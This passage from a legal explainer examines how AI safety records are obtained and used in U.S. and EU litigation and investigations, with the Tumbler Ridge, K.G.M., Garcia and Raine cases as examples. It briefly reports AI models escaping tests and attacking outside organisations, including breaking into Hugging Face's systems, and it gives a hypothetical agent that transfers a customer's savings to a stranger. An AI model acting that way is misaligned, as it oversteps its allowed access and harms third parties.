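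The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York do not require a document called a safety case, or require a regulator to accept one before a company releases a frontier model. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because the justification in its model report has the central parts of a safety case, but a company does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

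Elsewhere, a company can usually decide whether to write a safety case, who reviews it and whether to stop writing them, though a promise to write one may be harder to abandon. If the framework that a large developer publishes under California's SB 53 promised a safety case before each release, releasing a model without one could be a violation. The same promise in a blog post wouldn't have that effect under SB 53.

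It therefore matters where a company makes the promise and which activities the promise covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) addresses both the Californian and EU laws. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, for certain risks, to models it uses internally. A safety case for a training run could fall outside that framework, even if the run carried serious risks.

In a lawsuit, a voluntary safety case can show what the company believed and which evidence it relied on, but a judge or jury does not have to accept its conclusion. In the crisis chatbot example, the family of a user who closed the app after four minutes would probably ask who had seen the empty row in the table and why the company released the product anyway.

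## How do investigators and opposing lawyers obtain the records?

Opposing lawyers in an American lawsuit can use discovery to obtain even documents that hurt the company holding them, and regulators can demand records without suing first. A company can object that a request is irrelevant or too burdensome, or that the law protects a document, but a judge may overrule the objection. The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have already raised several of these issues.

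### The Tumbler Ridge cases

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI says it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

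In April, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the company negligently failed to warn the police and knowingly released a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school filed their own complaints. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these complaints, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province announced its own lawsuit on 21 September (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). By November there were 41 lawsuits.

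The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees reviewed the first account, saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The September complaints add that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. OpenAI has said it concluded the conversations did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. No court had decided these claims by early December.

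The most useful records here would be the employees' messages about the account and the version of the threshold in force in June 2025. They could show who made the decision and whether it followed the company's rule, but not whether a call to the police would have prevented a shooting eight months later.

Altman apologised in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The apology confirms that OpenAI did not call them, but not that the law required it to. On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports their arguments that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games.

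Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

The two sides also disagree about where the evidence is. In September OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and a local court could compel them more easily (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California. Both could be right, because they mean different records. Police, school and medical files are probably in Canada, and an American court would normally need a Canadian court's help to get them. The records of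 what OpenAI's reviewers knew are more likely to be in California.

### The duty to preserve

A company can normally delete old records on a schedule. But once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, American law requires it to keep anything that may be relevant. Its lawyers send staff an instruction called a litigation hold, and engineers have to switch off automatic deletion for the data it covers.

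Suppose a chatbot company deletes its logs after 90 days. It bans a user on 1 June, and the user attacks somebody the following February. Unless the ban made a lawsuit foreseeable, the company could lawfully have deleted the logs by the end of August, more than five months before the attack. A rule requiring companies to keep the records of banned accounts longer would solve this problem, but it would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

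If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, and nobody can restore or replace them, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company, require a finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them, not just that it was careless.

In a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*, she wrote that OpenAI had not said whether it had taken steps to preserve the data, or even whether it could. Three days later, she refused to reconsider the order.

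In July 2026 the publishers asked a judge to penalise OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accuse it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content.

### Requests and objections

Before trial, lawyers can request documents from a company, send it written questions and question its staff under oath. A document request must be relevant and proportionate, meaning its likely value must justify the cost and intrusion.

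The publishers in the copyright case asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, but later fought an order to hand over that number. In a December memorandum, OpenAI (2025) called the scale of the disclosure "irreconcilable" with the proportionality requirement.

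District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He agreed with Wang that three measures protected users: the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and an existing order restricting who could see the material. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to the National Law Review, so the sample was at most about 0.1 percent of them.

Although this dispute is about copyright, the same reasoning could help a plaintiff in a safety case. One user's conversations might show that a safeguard failed once, but an expert could use a random sample of other users' conversations to estimate how often it fails. The plaintiff would still have to explain why the failure rate matters to the claim, and conversations about suicide are more sensitive than most.

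### Lawyer-client privilege and work product

A company can withhold some relevant documents, though it usually has to list them so that the other side can challenge the decision. Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make it privileged.

In the earlier example, the invented chatbot company's reviewers would leave about 4,100 true alerts unread each month. If the safety manager asks a lawyer whether this could lead to lawsuits, the question and the answer are probably privileged, but the staffing plan and the alert forecast are not, even if the manager attaches them to the question. The other side can also question the manager under oath about how many alerts went unread.

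The work-product rule protects material that a party or its representatives, including lawyers and consultants, prepare because they expect litigation. But the other side can sometimes obtain factual work product if it has a substantial need and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. A lawyer's opinions and strategy have much stronger protection.

Companies therefore have a reason to hire outside safety assessors through their lawyers. A 2020 ruling against the American bank Capital One is the best-known test of whether this works.

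### The Capital One ruling

In July 2019, Capital One discovered that a hacker had taken data about roughly 100 million people in the United States. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services on the same payment terms, but with Mandiant working under the lawyers' direction and sending its report to them.

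Customers sued Capital One and asked for Mandiant's report, which the bank claimed was work product. Under that court's test, the bank had to show both that Mandiant wrote the report because of expected litigation and that it would not have written a substantially similar one otherwise.

Magistrate Judge John Anderson accepted that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant began its work, but found that Capital One had failed the second part of the test. The bank would have needed to find out how the hacker got in even if nobody had sued. It had paid Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" expense, not a legal one. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm, which suggested it had business uses. Anderson ordered the bank to hand over the report in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

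An AI company that has its lawyers re-sign an existing red-teaming contract, without changing the work, could expect a similar result. A better approach is to run two inquiries, one for legal advice and one for ordinary business reasons. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota largely protected the legal investigation of a data breach at the retailer Target from disclosure, partly because another team had investigated the same breach for business reasons. Running two inquiries costs more, and the other side can still get the business report.

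Assessments from before a product's release are even harder to protect in this way. A company has to test its model to decide whether to release it, and the EU rules require a report on the results. The company would have written much the same document even if it had not expected a lawsuit. Courts outside Virginia, where Anderson sat, do not have to follow his ruling, but federal courts in Washington, D.C., and Pennsylvania reached similar results about other breach reports in 2021.

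A company generally cannot cite a privileged assessment as proof of its care and still keep that assessment secret. If it voluntarily gives a privileged report to a regulator, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question would treat the privilege as lost against private plaintiffs too.

### Protective orders and public release

During discovery, a protective order can limit who may see confidential documents, sometimes to outside lawyers and experts only. Judges grant these orders fairly readily for trade secrets and private data. But once a party files a document with the court, American courts presume that it is public. To keep an important filing secret, a party usually has to give compelling reasons for sealing that particular document.

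In July 2025 Wang refused to seal filings about ChatGPT's training methods, although both OpenAI and the publishers had asked to keep parts of them secret, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). In *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-24*, the law professor Engstrom proposes a uniform federal rule that would write the presumption of public access into the procedural rules. She bases the proposal on a study of more than two million civil case files.

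In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep all of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that the defendants had not given the specific, compelling reasons required to outweigh the public's interest in access. She also called the "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because media reports had already made many of the conversations public.

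OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found the reference to privacy law vague. The motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or organisation in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts when certain communications services may disclose the contents of users' messages. The law clearly covers an email provider that stores messages between people. A chatbot company differs because its own product receives and answers the user's message. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

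That finding could matter well beyond this case because the Act has no general exception for civil discovery. If the Act covered chatbots, companies might use it to withhold other users' conversations from plaintiffs. But Corley decided only that OpenAI had not made its case. Another company might present better arguments, and other judges don't have to follow her.

The judge allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested, mainly of practical guidance on weapons and explosives, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing those passages. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the cases. She ordered the release of the other conversations on 8 December. Her ruling did not decide whether OpenAI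 was negligent.

### Getting a record into evidence

Lawyers who have a document may still be unable to show it to a jury. They must prove that it is relevant and genuine, and they must deal with the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Most written records fit that definition, so lawyers need an exception to the rule or another way around it.

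Plaintiffs can usually get a company's internal records admitted as evidence more easily than the company can. Under the federal rules, a company's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. This includes statements employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked there. If a reviewer at the company wrote, "This is a credible threat and we should call the police," the plaintiffs could offer the note against the company without first showing that the reviewer was right. If the reviewer said the same thing to a journalist after leaving the company, this rule would not apply, and the plaintiffs would probably have to call the reviewer as a witness.

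The company can't use that route to introduce its own records. It usually relies on the exception for business records, which has four main conditions:

1. Somebody with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
2. The company kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
3. Making such records was a regular practice.
4. The other side has not shown that the record is untrustworthy.

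A log that reviewers fill in every day should qualify as a business record. A memo that a manager writes after a death to explain why the team acted reasonably probably would not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to let a railway use as a business record a statement about a collision that its train driver had given before he died, because the statement was mainly useful for litigation rather than for running the railway.

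Some records aren't hearsay because lawyers don't offer them to prove that their contents are true. If the plaintiffs use the shooter's messages to show what OpenAI's reviewers had read, it doesn't matter whether the messages were sincere. Many courts also hold that a purely automatic alert isn't hearsay because no person made a statement, though whoever offers the alert must still show that the software worked reliably. Other rules can keep a record out, including one that limits evidence of repairs made after an accident.

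### The FTC subpoenas

Regulators can start gathering records much earlier than plaintiffs. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena the agency uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the inquiry began that summer.

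The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against deceptive practices. If a test report from May showed that a protection for teenagers often failed, and an advertisement in June promised that it was reliable, the two documents together could support a deception case even if neither would alone.

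On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing an agency spokesperson, that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Witnesses can provide information that documents leave out, such as who objected to a release in a meeting where nobody took notes.

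The FTC can demand documents without first finding that a company broke the law, and the company can ask it to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The law exempts documents obtained this way from public-records requests, so people outside the agency may not see them unless it brings a case. Private plaintiffs can ask the company for the same documents, but a judge would decide whether they were relevant to that lawsuit.

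### The European Commission's powers and inquiries

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

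The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies if a developer ignores a formal demand for documents or supplies misleading information, so a developer could be fined as much for hiding a bad test result as for the violation it reveals. The Commission can use these powers without a private lawsuit, but people who sue in European courts have to rely on court-ordered disclosure.

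Privilege may also be narrower in Europe. In competition investigations, EU courts protect a company's communications with independent lawyers but not those with in-house lawyers. If the same rule applied to AI investigations, the Commission could obtain internal legal memos that an American court would protect.

In October 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic for information about tests in which its Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted more detail, including whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisation. She cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed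 only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

Any investigation would have to deal with the AI Act's research exemption, which generally covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers question whether the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during tests. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

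The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The agents reached real computer systems, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory test doesn't easily fit that definition. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale in the EU at the time, because the developer would already have had to assess and reduce its systemic risks. Training records and version logs could show how closely the model in each test matched one that customers were using.

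## How do courts use the records to judge negligence and defective design?

Once a judge has admitted a safety record, its effect depends on which legal question it helps to answer. Judges decide some of these questions, such as whether the company owed the injured person a duty of care, and usually leave the rest to a jury. One record can help both sides. A report showing that a self-harm detector missed 8 percent of risky conversations is evidence that the company tested the detector, but also that it knew about the misses.

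### The legal questions

Suppose the invented chatbot company from the earlier examples releases its product knowing that reviewers will leave about 4,100 true alerts unread each month. A user then dies by suicide, and the operating log shows that nobody opened the alert about him. His family sues for negligence and defective design.

The family first has to show that the company owed the user a duty of care. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts now define this duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants rarely contest it. The duty is harder to establish when a user harms somebody else, which is why OpenAI disputes it in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Records matter less at this step because duty is a question of law. But if the company had publicly promised that staff would review every serious alert,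 the family could argue that it had taken on a duty to do so carefully.

The family would use risk assessments, complaints and earlier incident reports to show that the harm was foreseeable. The alert forecast would help them a great deal, since a company that predicted thousands of unread alerts could hardly claim that an unread alert was unforeseeable. If a careful risk assessment before the release had covered this danger and found no sign of it, the company could rely on that. According to Choi, the exact manner of the injury doesn't have to be foreseeable, so the company could not defend itself by showing that nobody had predicted what the model would write.

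To show a lack of reasonable care, the family would compare the company's conduct, as documented in test reports, staffing plans and release approvals, with what a reasonable company in its position would have done. Lawyers establish that standard using rival companies' practices, published research and expert witnesses. Choi notes that a developer can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique but doesn't have to adopt cutting-edge research. The most helpful record for the company's defense would be a note showing that it had considered hiring night staff or admitting fewer users and giving sound reasons for its choice.

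*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes several tests for design defects, which vary by state. A court may consider whether the product worked as a consumer would expect, whether its risks outweighed its usefulness, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. Plaintiffs therefore look for designs that the company rejected. If engineers had built a version that kept users in crisis connected until a reviewer arrived, and a manager dropped it to save money, the family could cite that version as a safer design. If the company had dropped it because users in tests closed the app sooner, the records of that decision would help the company.

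In a failure-to-warn claim, lawyers need to know when the company learned of the danger and what the user saw, so a log of the notices the user was shown may matter more than the terms of service. A warning doesn't excuse a danger that the company could more reasonably have reduced by changing the design.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The operating log shows that nobody opened the alert, but not what would have happened if somebody had. Suppose the company's records of similar cases show that 70 percent of users accepted help when a reviewer contacted them. That would support the family, who have to prove only that their account is more likely true than not. If the figure were 20 percent, the company would argue that a reviewer would probably have made no difference. Either side could object that this user was different from the users in those cases.

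Punitive damages are an extra sum meant to punish the company, and ordinary carelessness isn't enough to justify them. In California the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not". A company normally has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or other senior decision-maker took part in the conduct or approved it. Records of who approved the release therefore matter, as do messages showing what that person had read. A written debate in which managers took the danger seriously would help the company, even if they made the wrong decision.

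### Industry custom and voluntary standards

The 1932 tugboat case mentioned earlier, *The T.J. Hooper*, is the standard authority on common industry practice. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter, and two coal barges sank in a storm. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what precautions are required.

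An AI company therefore can't defend itself just by showing that none of its rivals reviewed alerts at night. But custom is still evidence. If five of the company's six rivals reviewed alerts at night, the family could use that to show that night reviews were practical and that the company should have known about them.

Hurwitz and Lu studied how American courts treat custom and formal technical standards in 107 reported cases, on subjects ranging from power lines to bicycle helmets. They found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case, and that failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to make a company liable. Courts consider what a party is using the standard to prove, whether the standard applies to the defendant and the risk, whether it existed at the time, and whether a reliable expert is presenting it.

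Courts can also consider a company's own policies when judging whether it took due care. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated an industry electrical code and the company's internal standards as relevant to that question, but not binding on either side. By the same reasoning, if an AI company broke its own rule on reviewing alerts, the plaintiff would have useful evidence but would not automatically win the case.

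Courts disagree about whether juries in product liability cases should hear about standards. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a manufacturer can't use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that a design is safe under the state's risk-utility test. It reasoned that such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. A Pennsylvania jury might therefore hear about an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on a negligence claim, but not on a strict liability claim about the same chatbot. California allows evidence of industry custom for some purposes.

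The survey is a better guide to the issues courts consider than to how often each side wins. Hurwitz and Lu searched only reported decisions and say their sample isn't comprehensive. They also used ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case summaries and to draft the findings, which they then reviewed and revised.

They expect AI standards to carry less weight than older ones, at least for now. Custom is valuable largely because it reflects what an industry has learned from its accidents, and AI companies have had little time to learn. Choi adds that NIST's framework leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". A company that follows it can show that its process was orderly, but still has to justify the threshold it chose.

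### Judging the developer or the product

Choi argues that courts should focus on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. In his view, product liability draws attention to unsafe features and lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. He also doubts that an AI system is a "product" in the usual sense when teams keep adjusting it after release. Under this approach, the most important records would show what staff knew, which tests they ran and who approved the result.

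The standard of care determines how strict this would be. Choi suggests that courts might treat AI developers like doctors, who are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their profession. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following any of them is enough. This standard would suit a field whose methods change quickly, but it would give custom far more weight than Hand did. Developers would at least have to testify about what the accepted practices are, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable ones.

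Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also prefers negligence, for different reasons. He argues that it is flexible enough for models that can do many kinds of work, and that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Product liability is narrower and, for example, fits poorly when a company uses a model only internally. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, Hugging Face had not bought a defective product, but it could still try to prove that OpenAI had run the test carelessly.

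Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence, similar to a rule that already exists in product liability law. A plaintiff could get to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. Suppose an AI agent sends a customer's savings to a stranger. Normally the customer would have to show what the developer did wrong, perhaps by using test reports that only the developer has. Under the doctrine, the log of the transfer might be enough to get to a jury.

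The two scholars therefore agree on the main legal basis but would use different evidence. Choi's approach relies mainly on the developer's internal records, while Ramakrishnan's doctrine would help people who can't get or understand those records.

### The Hand formula

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Hand proposed a way to decide how much care is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

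Few safeguards remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between a safeguard's cost and how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose a chatbot company could spend $2 million a year on more reviewers, which would reduce the expected number of serious injuries from six a year to two. If each injury causes $1 million of harm, the reviewers would prevent $4 million of harm a year for $2 million, so not hiring them would be negligent.

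Suppose a second safeguard costs $3 million and would reduce the remaining injuries from two to one. It would prevent only $1 million of harm, so the formula doesn't require it. A company can therefore be careful and still have a product that sometimes hurts people.

Different safety records supply the numbers:

| Number | Possible source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million cost | Budget or rejected proposal | May leave out costs to users |
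| Six injuries without the safeguard | Incident reports, complaints, operating logs | Few events, and some go unreported |
| Two injuries with the safeguard | Test report or limited trial | Real use may differ from the test |
| $1 million per injury | Medical costs, past settlements | People disagree about the value of health and life |

The estimate of six injuries is uncertain because yearly counts vary by chance. If the company recorded six last year, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 13. If the safeguard prevents two thirds of injuries, it would save about $1.5 million a year at the low end of that range and nearly $9 million at the high end. Rejecting the safeguard would be negligent at the high end but not at the low end.

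The cost estimate can also be wrong. If the new reviewers also interrupted 100,000 harmless conversations a year, and each interruption cost the user $25 in time and annoyance, the total cost would rise to $4.5 million, more than the $4 million saved. But $1 million is far too low a value for a death. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one at more than $13 million, so a safeguard that prevented one death a year would easily justify its cost.

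A court should use the figures that the company had, or should have had, when it made its decision. An estimate can be reasonable even if a later incident shows it was wrong. Juries rarely hear the formula. They usually have to decide what a reasonable company would have done, and lawyers can use the same records to argue about that.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., or Kaley, who had used their apps compulsively as a child. The lawsuit was a test case for about 2,000 similar ones, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

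Meta and YouTube had tried to stop the case by relying on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that features such as infinite scrolling could themselves cause harm, even if they did so by keeping people watching other people's posts. She left the jury to decide whether they had. She also refused to let Meta use its own written answers to the plaintiffs' questions as evidence that some of its affiliates had played no part, because California law lets only the opposing side use such answers.

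The claims that went to trial were negligence and negligent failure to warn, not strict product liability. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) contains seven questions about Meta, and the jury answered yes to all of them:

| What the jury decided about Meta | Legal question |
|---|---|
| It was negligent in designing or operating Instagram | Reasonable care |
| That negligence was a substantial factor in the harm | Causation |
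| It knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors | Foreseeability |
| It knew, or should have known, that users wouldn't realise this | Warning |
| It failed to warn them adequately | Warning |
| A reasonable company would have warned them or explained safe use | Warning and reasonable care |
| The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm | Causation |

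The form doesn't include duty because that was for the judge to decide. Jurors didn't have to find that Meta actually knew of the danger. It was enough that Meta should have known, a point some news reports omitted. However, on a second *Verdict Form*, the jurors found by clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70 percent of the responsibility. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that jurors split 10 to 2 on the negligence questions and 9 to 3 on damages and the division of responsibility, with nine votes enough to decide each question.

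Kaley's lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. One stated that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, by her lawyers at the Lanier Law Firm, describes a Meta estimate that more than 4 million children under 13 used Instagram in 2015. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. He also said her lawyers were mischaracterising the documents, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*.

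These documents were good evidence that Meta knew children were using Instagram and wanted to keep them. They were much weaker evidence of why Kaley became depressed. On that question, the jury heard from Kaley, therapists and experts. The companies pointed to her medical records, which described abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause. But Kaley had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, not the sole cause.

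YouTube also used its own data. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports YouTube's evidence that the plaintiff had spent an average of about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos. Even if that figure is accurate, it may cover only part of her claim. She said she had used YouTube since she was six, but YouTube launched Shorts in 2020, when she was about 14. Her case also concerned autoplay, a separate feature.

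On the warning claim, the companies argued that no warning would have changed anything, since Kaley had never read Instagram's terms of service. Her side replied that a proper warning would have been large and prominent, and her mother testified that she would never have given Kaley a phone if she had known of the dangers.

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to order a new trial and let the punitive damages stand. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of the content. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). They may have a serious argument. A critique from the think tank AEI contends that the plaintiffs' lawyers got around Section 230 and the First Amendment by treating services that convey speech as defectively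 designed products.

### New Mexico v. Meta

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The award was a civil penalty under the state's consumer protection law, not compensation for injured users. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), the jury imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which works out to 75,000 violations.

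The state used internal messages and expert testimony to argue that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings about dangers to children. In a deception case, the comparison between private and public statements matters most. An internal warning can contradict a public promise of safety even if nobody can prove that a particular child was harmed as a result.

In August, after a separate phase before a judge, the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to change how its platforms work, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. The two awards total $942 million. In October, Meta was ordered to pay $25 billion in a different New Mexico case, over privacy and content moderation on Facebook, according to the Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

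### What carries over to AI

These verdicts show that juries will read a technology company's internal documents closely and may punish it for what they find. They are a weaker guide to the law on chatbots, because a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts and an appeals court could still overturn the Los Angeles one.

The harm is also different in most chatbot cases, where the plaintiffs complain about what the chatbot wrote. In K.G.M., jurors had to ignore the content of posts and consider only features such as scrolling and autoplay. Choi thinks there is substantial doubt that Section 230 protects AI companies, since the system produces the words itself instead of passing on a user's post. This could make chatbot cases easier to bring, but companies can still argue that the First Amendment protects the output.

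A safer design may be harder to define for a chatbot. A company can switch off autoplay and know exactly what will change. If it retrains a model to be more cautious about self-harm, the model may also refuse to talk to people who would have benefited. The plaintiff therefore needs test results for the safer version, not just a description. But causation may be easier to study, because a chatbot company may have the full conversation, while Kaley's lawyers had to explain the effects of years of scrolling.

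### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the app was defective and that the defendants had failed to protect children.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. A failure to check users' ages, for example, could be a design defect. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

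The ruling was important but limited. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway didn't find that the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with families in several other states, so no jury compared the company's test reports and design decisions with Garcia's account. The settlement wasn't a finding of liability either, and other judges don't have to follow Conway's distinction between the app and its expression.

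### Raine v. OpenAI

A trial in the Raines' case against OpenAI would test similar records much more fully. The case was still pending in early December 2026. Besides the changes to the self-harm rules described earlier, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch the model before a Google event, and that it overruled staff who wanted more time.

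If the test schedule and staff messages supported this, they would be evidence of a lack of reasonable care, but they wouldn't be enough by themselves. A week of testing might be adequate for some dangers, and the family would still have to show that longer testing would probably have exposed the weakness in long conversations and led OpenAI to fix it. A draft test plan that included long conversations, with a note explaining why somebody had removed them, would be much stronger evidence than the length of the test.

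The family points out that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted material outright, and argues that OpenAI could have made it safer by having it refuse conversations about suicide too. The comparison shows that OpenAI could build firm refusals, but not that refusing would have been safer for a boy in crisis. Experts would need to compare outcomes under different designs to settle that.

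In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed what it called the boy's misuse of the product. It cited terms of use that require under-18s to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass safeguards. The family could reply that both kinds of misuse were foreseeable, particularly if the company's records show how many children were using ChatGPT or how easily people got around its safeguards.

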